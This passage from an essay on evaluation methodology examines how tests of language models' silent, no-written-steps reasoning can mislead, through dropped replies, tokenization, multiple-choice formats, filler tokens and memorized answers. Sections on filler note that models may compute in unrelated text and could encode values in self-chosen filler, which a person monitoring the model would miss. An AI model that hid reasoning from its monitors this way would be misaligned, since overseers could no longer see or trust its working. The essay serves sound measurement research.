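There is no clean run for Opus 4.6. The main results give it 61.7% without filler and 91.7% with it, a gain of 30 points and by far the largest among the 13 models. (The appendix gives 90.7% for what seems to be the same setting.) The 91.7% score comes from fewer than 100 of the 1,000 problems. When extra examples cut the share of replies with steps from 90% to 68%, the score on the remaining replies fell by ten points. This drop would be expected if the problems the model had been answering at once were mainly the easier ones.

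The starting score of 61.7% has the same weakness. Baherwani and colleagues don't report how many replies they dropped in that run, but the number can be estimated from the margin of error. They describe their margins as 95% confidence intervals, but the sizes match a single standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of replies. For 57.0% on 1,000 problems, this formula gives 1.6 points, the margin they print. For Opus 4.6 without filler they print 2.4 points, which implies about 400 replies. They therefore seem to have dropped about 60% of its replies without filler and 90% with it. If the dropped replies were counted, the score could be anywhere from about 25% to 85% without filler and from 9% to 99% with it. Opus 4.6 may well have gained from the filler, as Opus 4.5 did, but these scores aren't enough to show that it did.

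By the same check, Opus 4.6's 7-point gain on four-digit multiplication looks sound, because its margins fit the full 1,000 replies both with and without filler. GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on nested arithmetic is more doubtful, because its margins suggest that the researchers kept nearly all its replies without filler but only about half with it. Baherwani and colleagues put an asterisk beside the models they could not prefill and warn of selection effects, but the asterisk doesn't show what share of the replies is missing. To their credit, they claim gains of up to 13 points in their abstract and leave out the 30-point gain.

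### Two models scored on different questions

Latent composability covers only the questions whose two single facts the model knows. Models know different facts, so the denominator differs from model to model.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on the 7,232 questions of the SOCRATES dataset. GPT-4o had slightly more successes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 438 against 434, but a lower latent composability, 7.6% against 8.4%. Dividing the successes by these percentages shows that about 5,760 questions were counted for GPT-4o and 5,170 for Claude. GPT-4o probably knew more of the single facts, which gave it more chances to fail, so its lower percentage may not mean that it is worse at combining facts.

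The effect can be much larger, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose two models both know the facts behind 300 questions about famous people, and only the larger model knows the facts behind another 500 about obscure people. Without writing out steps, the smaller model answers 40% of the famous questions correctly. The larger model answers 50% of the famous questions and 20% of the obscure ones, or 250 out of 800 (31%). Its latent composability is therefore 9 points lower, even though it does better on the questions whose facts both models know.

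Yang and colleagues call such comparisons misleading and use a common subset instead. They keep a question only if every model answered both single-fact questions correctly and none gave a reply that had to be excluded. They call the result comparative latent composability. In the invented case, it would be 50% against 40% on the 300 shared questions.

Comparing models only on their common subset of questions reduces the sample. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points, or 118 questions, which implies a subset of about 1,760, less than a third of the questions in GPT-4o's own score. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points, or 31 questions, on roughly 1,290. Adding a model to a comparison can shrink the subset but never enlarge it, and the remaining questions are the ones the least knowledgeable model could handle. A comparative score therefore does not measure how the stronger model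 combines facts that the weaker one never learned.

Percentages from small subsets are also noisy. In several charts, Yang and colleagues leave out any model with fewer than 30 questions in its denominator. Even with 30 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. SOCRATES has only 166 questions with a country as the bridge entity, and after the researchers applied one further filter, only five models still had at least 30.

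Even when models are scored on a common subset of questions, the overall percentage depends on the mix of question types. About 96% of the SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.7% on those and 82.6% on the ones with a country, so its overall score of 8.4% mostly reflects the year questions. On a dataset with equal numbers of these two types, it would have scored about 45%. Reporting a separate score for each type avoids this problem, but each score then rests on a smaller sample.

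A common subset can also help when one model is tested in two settings. Greenblatt compares each model with and without filler on the same problems. Such paired comparisons can detect small changes because a model tends to get the same problems right both times. Discarding replies breaks the pairing, but a tester can restore it by keeping only the problems with an answer-only reply in both settings. For Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, that would leave fewer than 100 problems. These are presumably easy, so the result would apply only to easy problems, where accuracy has little room to improve.

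### Dropping, failing or asking again

A tester can drop a reply that breaks the instructions, count it as wrong, or ask the question again. In the example with 1,000 questions, this choice changes the reported score by more than 40 points.

| What the tester does with replies that contain steps | Reported score (true score 55%) |
|---|---|
| Drops them | 83% |
| Counts them as wrong | 41.5% |
| Asks up to 3 times, then drops | 75% |
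| Asks up to 10 times, then drops | 62% |
| Asks until the model answers at once | 55% |

Dropping replies that contain written steps is defensible when the model almost always obeys the instruction not to write them, as Opus 4.5 did in the two clean set-ups. Yang and colleagues exclude a reply if the bridge entity comes before the answer, or if the model has listed several candidate answers, since their scorer accepts the right answer anywhere in the text. But they check only replies that reached the right answer, so a reply that contains steps and ends in a wrong answer still counts as a failure. When written steps nearly always lead to the right answer, this hardly differs from dropping every such reply. In the example, with steps that succeed 95% of the time, it gives 415 out of 525, or 79%. When steps often go wrong, the rule lowers the score by an amount that depends on how well the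 model reasons in writing, which the test is not meant to measure.

In his two-hop and three-hop tests, Greenblatt marked replies as wrong if they broke the instruction not to write out steps. This keeps every question in the denominator, so it can't overstate silent ability the way dropping those replies does. But the score then depends on obedience as well as ability. Qwen3-235B almost never followed the instruction on school word problems in Lei and colleagues' tests, so under this rule it could score at most 0.5% on them, which would reveal almost nothing about its arithmetic. The score is best read as a lower bound, and it is a poor basis for claiming that a model has to write its steps down.

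Asking again can remove the bias, but only under conditions that a tester has to check. It works in the example if each reply to a hard question has a 10% chance of being an immediate answer. The tester then needs about ten attempts for each hard question and about 5,600 requests in all, and a limit of three attempts leaves most of the inflation in place. Asking again doesn't help if the software always picks the most likely next token, as Yang and colleagues had it do for the models they ran themselves, because the model will give essentially the same reply every time. Even unlimited attempts would overstate a model's accuracy if it answers a question immediately mainly on the attempts where that answer would be right.

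When asking again is too expensive, a tester can score easy and hard questions separately and weight the results by the original mix. In the example this gives (90 + 20) ÷ 2 = 55%. The score on hard questions comes from only 50 replies, so its standard error is nearly 6 points. The method also assumes that whether the model writes out steps is random within each group, and it needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the test. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 rate competition problems on a ten-point scale, and the model's accuracy when answering immediately fell fairly smoothly as the rating rose. For generated arithmetic, the number of operations might work.

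Readers can judge a score only if the report gives the number of questions asked and the number scored, for every model and every setting. A single figure for the whole study would hide the differences between settings that distort results, such as the 60% and 90% of replies that Baherwani and colleagues seem to have dropped for Opus 4.6. The report should also state the rule for excluding a reply, including whether it applies to wrong answers, and give the score both with all excluded replies counted as wrong and with all of them counted as right. For composability, it should give each denominator and, where it compares models, the size of the common subset. Publishing the raw replies would let others apply a different rule.

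## How the form of the prompt and the answer changes the score

Even if a tester asks every question, counts every reply and finds no written steps, the score still depends on whether the model has to write a number or pick a letter, how many solved examples come first, and what comes between the question and the answer. Many of these choices move the score by a few points, but adding ten solved examples raised one model's score from 0% to 90.6% on the same thousand problems.

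### Answers longer than one token

A model can give an answer in a single forward pass only if the answer is one token long. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, group digits in threes from the left. For example, 4,831 × 2,967 = 14,333,577, and a model with such a tokenizer writes the product as 143, 335 and 77, which takes three passes. The second pass has 143 in its input and the third has 143335, so each can build on digits from earlier passes. If every digit has its own token, the same answer takes eight passes.

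Some pieces are harder than others. Rounding gives 143, since 4,830 × 2,970 = 14,345,100 starts with the same digits. Multiplying the last two digits of each number gives 77, since 31 × 67 = 2,077. The middle piece, 335, depends on every digit in the question, and the model has to produce it after writing only 143. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) describes the same pattern, with high accuracy on the outer digits of a product and low accuracy in the middle.

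*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral, open models that write one digit per token. On products of two five-digit numbers, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average confidence of 0.86 in the correct first digit but only 0.13 in the correct last digit, which takes just a one-digit multiplication to compute. Its confidence in the last digit rose to 0.43 when it was given all the earlier digits, although they aren't needed to compute it. In one example, the most likely token in the last place was the one that ends the answer. The model had probably lost track of how long the product should be, which is a different problem from being unable to multiply.

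Testers often don't know how many passes a model gets, because that depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one-digit tokens, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have tokens for numbers of up to three digits. With a closed model, a tester can lengthen a number one digit at a time and watch the provider's token counter. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that for two Claude models the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on up to the fortieth. This suggests that the models group digits in threes from the left, though the provider describes its counts as estimates.

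This may have affected some of the scores that Baherwani and colleagues collected. With ten solved examples, Qwen3-235B got 69.6% of four-digit multiplications right and Opus 4.5 got 71.8%. On nested arithmetic they got 11.0% and 45.8%. Qwen had seven or eight passes for each product, while Opus had three if it groups digits in threes. Extra passes should help less on nested arithmetic, where the intermediate values are not part of the answer. So Qwen may nearly match Opus on multiplication partly because it writes the product in smaller pieces, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell from these scores.

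Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, ran a controlled version of this comparison. They trained small four-layer networks to add three-digit numbers and varied separately how the question and the answer were split. Networks that wrote one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, and networks that had to write the whole sum as one token did not. Baeumel and colleagues credit the answer side for the difference. Their learning curves support this, but their accuracy figures for the five best versions of each network are less clear:

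| Question split into | Answer split into | Sums right |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

The two mixed networks do equally well, so by this measure single digits on either side were nearly enough. The activations are more persuasive. Just before the answer, the networks that wrote single digits had worked out the first digit and almost nothing of the other two. (These networks wrote the units first. When they wrote the hundreds first, later digits became partly readable, because a carry can change the digit in front of it.)

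Baeumel and colleagues also read 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens, and 83 compared models that split them differently without noting the difference. Baeumel and colleagues say they can't estimate how much this distorts the results of large models.

The effect of answer length also depends on how the software picks each token. Baherwani and colleagues used sampling, which draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, after excluding the least likely ones. If the right token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, always taking the most likely token gives the right answer every time, while sampling gives it 73% of the time for a three-token answer and 43% for an eight-token one. A model with one-digit tokens therefore gets more passes but also more chances to sample a wrong token.

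*Tokenization counts* (2024) found that writing numbers with commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on arithmetic from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. The commas force the tokenizer to group digits by thousands and millions, whereas it usually groups them from the left. They probably also add tokens to the answer, which gives the model extra forward passes.

### Scoring only the first token

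To test a model in a single pass, a tester can keep every answer to one token, for example by using sums below 1,000. *All for One* (2025) calls this a common practice in research on arithmetic. The method works for Llama models but not for Qwen or Gemma, which split such numbers into digits.

The alternative is to allow long answers and score only the first token. But the first token can be right when the full answer is wrong. In the multiplication above, a model that can only estimate the product by rounding would pass with 143. Similarly, a model that begins its answer to the Olympics question with "United" may be about to write "United Kingdom", which hosted the Games in 1948 and 2012. First-token scoring is reliable for names only if no other plausible answer starts with the same token as the correct one.

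If the tester scores whole answers instead, token counts again help to reveal written steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports the average number of tokens that seven commercial and open models wrote per multiplication, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Five wrote 11 to 22, about what a number and its formatting need. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 101. Kimi K2 wrote 78, but only 13 per addition, so it was presumably writing out its working when it multiplied.

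### Letting the model choose from a list

Multiple choice turns every answer into one letter, and so into one token, whatever the tokenizer does with numbers or names. In exchange, the model can now be right by luck. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among K options on the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k) ÷ K

A model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest scores 55% with four options and 46% with ten. A tester can work back from the score to estimate the share of questions the model can answer, but only if the guesses are blind, and usually they aren't. If only one of four options for 4,831 × 2,967 ends in 7 and is near 14 million, the model can find it without doing the full multiplication.

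Models can sometimes pick the right option even without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. It reached 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. Without that training it still got 23% on MMLU-Pro, more than twice the chance rate. A model that sees the question may not use cues in the options, so these figures don't show how much such cues add to an ordinary score. They do show that the chance rates, 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro, underestimate what a model can score without the question.

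Chandak and colleagues then compared the two formats question by question. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the hardest problems in the MATH set with and without options, and used a rule-based check on the free-form answers. The two formats agreed only slightly better than chance (0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement). In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer without the options. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removing the options lowered scores by more than 20 points. The models could write out steps in these comparisons, so the gap may be larger or smaller for immediate answers, but nothing suggests that it would disappear.

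Models also favour certain letters or positions. A model that always answers C scores 40% on a test where C is right for 40% of the questions, without solving any of them. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) measured the effect in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, taking the most probable letter as the answer, as an immediate-answer test would. It asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each appeared once in every position. The paper's flip rate is the share of questions for which the chosen option changes with the order.

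Every question that flips has at least one wrong answer among its K rotations, so the flip rate can't exceed K × (1 − accuracy). With four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of the questions can flip, and below 75% accuracy there is no limit. In the measurements, flips became much more common as accuracy fell (a rank correlation of −0.95). Immediate answers are usually less accurate than answers with written steps, so option order is likely to affect them more.

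Ok and colleagues tried two common fixes for models changing their answers when the options are reordered. Dividing out a model's general preference for each letter spread its answers more evenly over the letters, but almost as many answers still changed with the order. Combining the probabilities from one order and its reverse removed about a third of the changes, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option consistently. Fewer changes therefore don't necessarily mean more correct answers.

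*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, uses a simpler control. The tester puts the right option in each of the four positions in turn and computes the accuracy for each. If the model's choice doesn't depend on what the options contain, the four accuracies must add up to 100%, an average of 25%, however strongly it favours one position. In that study the average was within 2.2 points of the score from the original order, so position bias hardly mattered. It mattered more in *PageRecall* (2026), a test of question answering from scientific papers, in which the system chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Taking a vote over several orders raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%, a difference of only four answers. A model that shows no position bias at one level of difficulty may show it at another. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment on four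 commercial models in which position bias was detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

### Probabilities, written answers and lenient graders

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can get its answer to a multiple-choice question without having it write anything, usually by comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and taking the highest. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The model may be about to write "I believe the answer is A", in which case the four letters together have very little probability and their ranking may mean little. Or "A" may be the most likely token because the model is starting a sentence with the article.

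Scoring small chat models from 2023 and early 2024 by which answer letter was most likely as the first token, instead of by the answer they wrote, could seriously distort the results. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two methods gave different answers on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama 2 7B, with accuracy of 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. When the example in the prompt read "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) found accuracy of 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer for Gemma 7B, but almost no gap for Mistral 7B (53.2% and 53.6%).

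Both studies treat the written answer as the better measure, which is sensible when the aim is to find out what a chat model will tell its users. It may not be the better measure in a test of immediate answers. Gemma's extra 20 points could come from replies that opened with a polite phrase, or from replies that worked something out before naming a letter. Prefilling the reply up to the point where only a letter can follow would separate the two. If the model then picks its most likely token, both methods give the same answer.

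Comparisons between models can unintentionally mix scoring methods because many providers don't reveal token probabilities. In *MORABLES* (2025), GPT-4o's interface returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which always included the option letters, but Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning models provided no probabilities.

Free-form answers need a grader. If the reference answer is "United States", exact matching marks "USA" and "the United States of America" as wrong, and the model appears unable to combine two facts when it has only used a different name. A grader that accepts the right name anywhere in the reply would wrongly accept "the United Kingdom or the United States". Chandak and colleagues recommend giving a second model the reference answer and asking whether the reply means the same thing. On MATH, a grader with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost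 perfectly with a rule-based check (0.97). The much larger DeepSeek V3 scored 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. Graders without a reference erred mostly by accepting wrong answers.

They did not test such a grader on vague replies or replies that list several candidates. For immediate answers, the sensible rule is to accept any wording of the correct answer, such as another name for the right country, but only if it is the first answer given. The same applies to number formatting, since "14333577" and "14,333,577" are the same product.

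Converting an existing multiple-choice set to free answers also changes which questions are in it. More than half of the questions Chandak and colleagues started with had no single clear answer without the options, and the remaining ones leaned towards science and mathematics. If the multiple-choice score comes from the full set, a drop after conversion may be partly due to the different mix of questions. Chandak and colleagues avoided this by rerunning the multiple-choice version on only the remaining questions.

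### Solved examples and the choice of host

Qwen3.5-397B got 0.0% of four-digit multiplications right with no examples in the prompt and 90.6% with ten. Ten solved problems can't teach a network to multiply, and its weights were the same in both runs, so the examples must have shown it what kind of reply to give. This makes it hard to accept Baherwani and colleagues' description of the first result as a case where the model cannot solve the task. Someone who ran only the version without examples would have wrongly reported that the model could not do the task at all.

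The effect is smaller but still large in Qwen3-235B, which went from 57.3% with no examples to 70.3% with ten. Those are the starting scores in one set of experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. In another set, with the same model and kind of problem, the starting scores were about 42% and 64%. This difference between the two sets is larger than most of the effects the paper was written to measure, and the paper doesn't explain it.

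Changing the host can matter as much as changing the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% on multiplication through OpenRouter and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. On nested arithmetic, it scored 18.9% and 0.9%, respectively. A host may store the weights at a different precision, format the prompt differently, or leave some reasoning switched on. Only the last of these would make the higher score invalid. Because hosts can differ in these ways, Baherwani and colleagues compare each model only with itself and warn against reading their table as a ranking of models.

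### Meaningless text before the answer

Filler tokens have gone from useless to useful within about three years. In 2023, adding filler before the answer did not improve the scores of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common question sets. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) found that small networks could learn to use rows of dots, but only after special training, and only on problems that split into parts the network can work on in parallel. The paper added that larger models might give different results.

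Later models did gain from filler text. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), adding spaces, dots, dashes or line breaks raised the accuracy of open models on two multiple-choice sets by up to 12.4 points, the best result from many combinations of character and length. Smaller models usually gained more. Adding more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally uses to make texts equally long, badly hurt all but one of the models. Greenblatt found gains in Claude and Gemini models without any special training, including a rise from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions for Gemini 3 Pro.

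The place of the filler is decisive. Baherwani and colleagues put the word "pause", repeated, in different positions for Opus 4.5:

| Filler | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| After the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| After the question, written by the model | 82.0% | 53.5% |

Each position in a transformer can draw only on the text before it, so the model can't use filler that comes before the question to work on the question. The small changes in that row, up in one task and down in the other, are within the margin of error. Telling the model what the filler was for made no difference either, since it scored 80.8% on multiplication without the hint.

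Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, also found no gain from filler before the question. They tested two open models on four tasks with filler after it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with | Kimi K2, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| A fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Last letter of a state capital | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
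| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The order of the filler mattered more than its content. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally when it added a fact to a number, while scrambled sequences left its score about ten points lower. A small net gain can also hide larger changes in individual answers. On the two-fact sums, filler turned 9% of DeepSeek V3's answers from wrong to right, but the score rose by only about three points, so filler must also have turned many right answers wrong.

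Not every model benefits from counting. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100. On nested arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 8.7, but no open model gained more than 1.5. On multiplication, the open models DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick gained 7.3 and 5.7 points. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either task.

That last result depends on the kind of filler. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and the digits of pi. The digits of pi and random numbers lowered its score on multiplication when the prompt had no examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. In general, the kinds that were best without examples became the worst with them. With 100 filler tokens, the average gain over all 17 kinds was under one point with or without examples, but adding the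 examples cut the standard deviation between kinds from 5.2 points to 1.2. A tester who tried only one kind of filler and one number of examples could have concluded that filler helps this model, harms it or does nothing.

### Is it still an immediate answer?

If the tester supplies the filler, the model still produces the first token of its answer in one forward pass, over a longer text. If the model writes a hundred filler tokens itself, it takes a hundred passes before the answer. Opus 4.5 scored nearly the same either way, so the number of passes is a poor criterion for whether a model reasoned without writing out its steps. A better criterion is whether the text before the answer can carry a result from one pass to the next, as a written "1984" can but a row of dots that is the same for every question can't.

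Filler also doesn't lengthen the chain of computation. At any position, a layer can read only what lower layers produced there or at earlier positions, so a chain of dependent steps has to fit into the same number of layers with or without filler. Filler does add room for parallel work, such as looking up two facts separately. For this purpose, a test with filler still counts as an immediate-answer test, as does one that repeats the question, because neither prompt contains reasoning steps.

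The argument is weaker when the model chooses its own filler, because the choice can carry information. A model could, in principle, write seven dots to store the number 7. Testers who let the model write the filler should fix the sequence and its length and keep every attempt. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to produce filler before solving systems of equations, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its score rose from 28.7% to 45.8% with counting as the filler. When they supplied the filler themselves, the score rose from 31% to 46%, so scoring only the attempts in which the model complied probably did little harm.

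A report should give scores both with and without filler, because they measure different things. The score without filler measures how the model does when a question is asked once. The score with filler is closer to what a person monitoring the model needs to know, because a model in ordinary use writes plenty of text that has little to do with the problem, and some of that text may give it room to compute. However, in one experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, a gain remained even when the filler could not draw on the question, so not all of the gain comes from extra work on the problem.

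### One prompt gives a lower bound

Even when the tester has ruled out written steps, luck and stored answers, one prompt gives only a lower bound on ability, because a wrong answer may be due to the prompt rather than a lack of ability. The bound can be very loose, as the 0.0% for Qwen3.5-397B was. Trying more prompts can only raise it. Failed prompts can't establish an upper bound, however many there are, but a thorough search that keeps failing is better evidence of inability than a single failed attempt.

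Searching for the best prompt can also inflate the score. On 1,000 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Suppose a tester tries 17 kinds of filler that make no real difference. If the errors were independent, the best of the 17 scores would be nearly 3 points too high on average. The excess is smaller when all 17 are tested on the same questions, because their errors are partly the same. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one half of the questions and reporting the score on the other half.

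Comparing models requires searching for a good prompt for each one. Counting to 100 helps Opus 4.5 but does nothing for Qwen3-235B, which gains from other filler, so using the same prompt for every model can favour some over others. It is fairer to test the same number of prompts on each model and choose among them using the same questions, although this still favours models whose best prompts are easy to find.

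## Memorized answers and contaminated test questions

A model can follow the format, with no hidden steps or dropped replies, and still give an answer it memorized in training. Leo Gao's question about uranium and Euler has been on a public web page since January 2023. When Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right every time, they may have added 92 and 76, or they may have memorized the answer, 168. Replacing uranium with gold (atomic number 79) would help to tell which. The correct answer becomes 155, and a model that still gives 168 is repeating a stored answer.

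The test assumes that the model has memorized the single facts, such as Euler's age at death, so that kind of memory is harmless. But if the training data contained the question together with its answer, which researchers call contamination, the model can recall 168 without doing the addition. A model may also have stored a link between part of a question and an answer, such as Scarlett Johansson and the United States, even if the question was not in its training data. Pan and colleagues class such links as shortcuts, which need different controls from contamination.

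### Why immediate answers are especially exposed

Recalling a stored answer takes no intermediate steps, so a ban on writing them costs the model nothing on those questions. Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share m of the questions and, answering at once, can work out a share a of the others. Then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

and contamination has added m × (1 − a) to the score. If m is 20%, a set of easy questions with a at 90% gains only 2 points. A set of hard questions with a at 5% gains 19 points, and the model appears to solve 24% of them silently. The largest errors therefore fall on the results that look most impressive.

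If the model can write out its steps, it might solve 95% of the same hard questions without contamination and 96% with it. Contamination therefore shrinks the measured gap between silent and written reasoning from 90 points to 72, although the model is no better at either.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model for mathematics. They took 500 word problems from the training questions of GSM8K, which the model's developers had reported using, and reworded each problem twice, once keeping the original numbers and once changing them. When the model wrote out its steps, it solved 94.6% of the problems with the original numbers and 96.2% of those with new numbers. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 42.3% and 33.2%. Answering immediately therefore lowered its score by 52 percentage points on the problems with the original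 numbers and by 63 points on those with new numbers.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a new way for models to write out their reasoning, reports only modest gains on GSM8K and MATH. It attributes this to contamination, since a model that remembers an answer gains little from better reasoning. The explanation is convenient but plausible, because the paper's measure of contamination on MATH was between 26% and 71% for four recent small models, against 15% for the baseline, Pythia-1.4B.

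### The same problems with new numbers

One control is to change a problem so that the stored answer becomes wrong. GSM-Symbolic (2024) did this for school word problems by replacing the fixed test with many controlled variants. Lan and colleagues applied the idea to answers given without written steps. In one of their problems, Jack has a stack of 6 books that is 12 inches thick, with 80 pages to the inch, so each book averages 160 pages. A reworded copy changes Jack to Maria and the books to tomes but keeps the numbers. An altered copy has 5 notebooks in a 15-inch stack, with 90 pages to the inch, so the answer becomes 270. One model wrote the altered copies and two others checked the answers.

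The questions came from two sets that both models had trained on and from GSM1k, a set of newly written grade-school math problems released in 2024, after the models were trained. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly without writing out any steps.

| Model | Questions | Original | Reworded, same numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM8K (trained on) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
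| DeepSeek-Math | MATH (trained on) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | MATH (trained on) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math | GSM1k (new) | 16.0% | – | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | GSM1k (new) | 23.3% | – | 22.2% |

On MATH, changing the numbers in the questions lowered the two models' scores by 17 and 18 points. By the formula above, drops of this size would occur if the models had memorized the answers to about 21% and 26% of the questions. Rewording alone removed only 30% to 43% of the advantage, so most of what they memorized doesn't depend on the exact wording.

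An altered problem may be harder than the original, which would weaken this control. Five people compared 200 pairs for Lan and colleagues and judged 187 of them equally difficult, with the altered version harder in 9. The nearly equal scores with written steps also suggest similar difficulty. But both checks concern problems solved with steps. Whether an intermediate result is 960 or 1,350 hardly matters to a person with a pencil, but it might matter to a network that has to hold the number internally. Scores around 95% also leave little room to detect a difference. The GSM1k rows are a better check. Neither model had seen those problems, and changing the numbers raised one immediate-answer score by 2 points and lowered the other by 1.

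Altering a question to rule out memorized answers can also change what it tests. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple alterations, which leave the original method working, from hard ones, which require a different method. Accuracy may drop on the hard ones only because the problems now require more skill, so only the simple ones work as a control for memorized answers. In factual questions, changing a name changes which facts the model needs. A tester who replaces Euler with a more obscure mathematician has to check again that the model knows that person's age at death.

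The developers of these two models openly trained them on the questions. Lan and colleagues also scored immediate answers to the public test questions of GSM8K and MATH, which should not be in anyone's training data.

| Model | GSM8K test, original | GSM8K test, new numbers | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math | 29.7% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 26.0% |
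| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 53.0% | 38.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.9% | 53.7% | 39.6% | 37.6% |

All eight differences favour the originals, but only GPT-4o's on MATH-500 reaches 5 points. Lan and colleagues convert each difference into a confidence score between 0.5 (no evidence of contamination) and 1. The score is an upper bound because it is calculated by assuming beforehand that contamination is as likely as not, then interpreting the data as favourably to contamination as possible. A result at the usual threshold of p = 0.05 gives a score of 0.71. On MATH-500, the confidence score was 0.98 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-5.1.

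GPT-5.1's low score is weak evidence that it is uncontaminated, because the score depends heavily on the number of questions. For a model that Lan and colleagues deliberately contaminated, a gap of 28% versus 18% gave a confidence of 0.58 on 50 questions, while almost the same gap gave 1.00 on 1,000 questions.

### When the old answer comes back

A lower average doesn't identify which answers came from memory. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages. They kept the problems that a model had solved with an empty thinking block in at least one of ten attempts, changed one number in each, and counted how often the model still gave the original answer. The models did so for 31%, 27% and 32% of the problems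 in English, and for 43% to 51% in Japanese.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but largely recompute. Their figures support the claim about memory better than the claim about recomputing. An old answer can return without being remembered, because about 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged and a model that guesses has ten attempts to hit the old answer by luck. Even when the models wrote out their steps, the old answer came back for 16% to 25% of the English problems. Subtracting those rates from the rates without written steps leaves 6 to 12 percentage points that probably reflect silent recall. But this check misses models that replace the old answer with a new wrong one, so the problems where the old answer did not return are not all cases of silent computation.

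They also argue against memorization by noting that the models solved 70% to 86% of reworded problems in English. But Lan and colleagues found that their models still mostly gave memorized answers after rewording, which undercuts this argument. To separate recall from calculation, a test has to change the problem so that the old answer is wrong.

### Searching for the question in the training data

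Few developers publish their training data, but when one does, anyone can search the data for the test questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), a study that deliberately contaminates models, notes that Pythia's public training data make it possible to verify that the model was clean before the contamination.

A search for exact text misses reworded copies. A problem about Jack's books and a reworded copy about Maria's tomes may share the numbers 12, 80 and 6 but few distinctive phrases. Training on such copies can still inflate test scores. Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six rewordings of each of 2,172 olympiad problems. In a sample of 1,000, the model then correctly answered 26.7% of the originals without writing out its steps, compared with 16.7% of the versions with new numbers.

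Finding a test question in the training data doesn't prove that the model memorized it, since a model may not retain a page that appeared there only once. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of models whose training data included test questions inserted a known number of times. On one test, models trained without the inserted questions already answered over 96% correctly, but accuracy rose for questions inserted more than 16 times.

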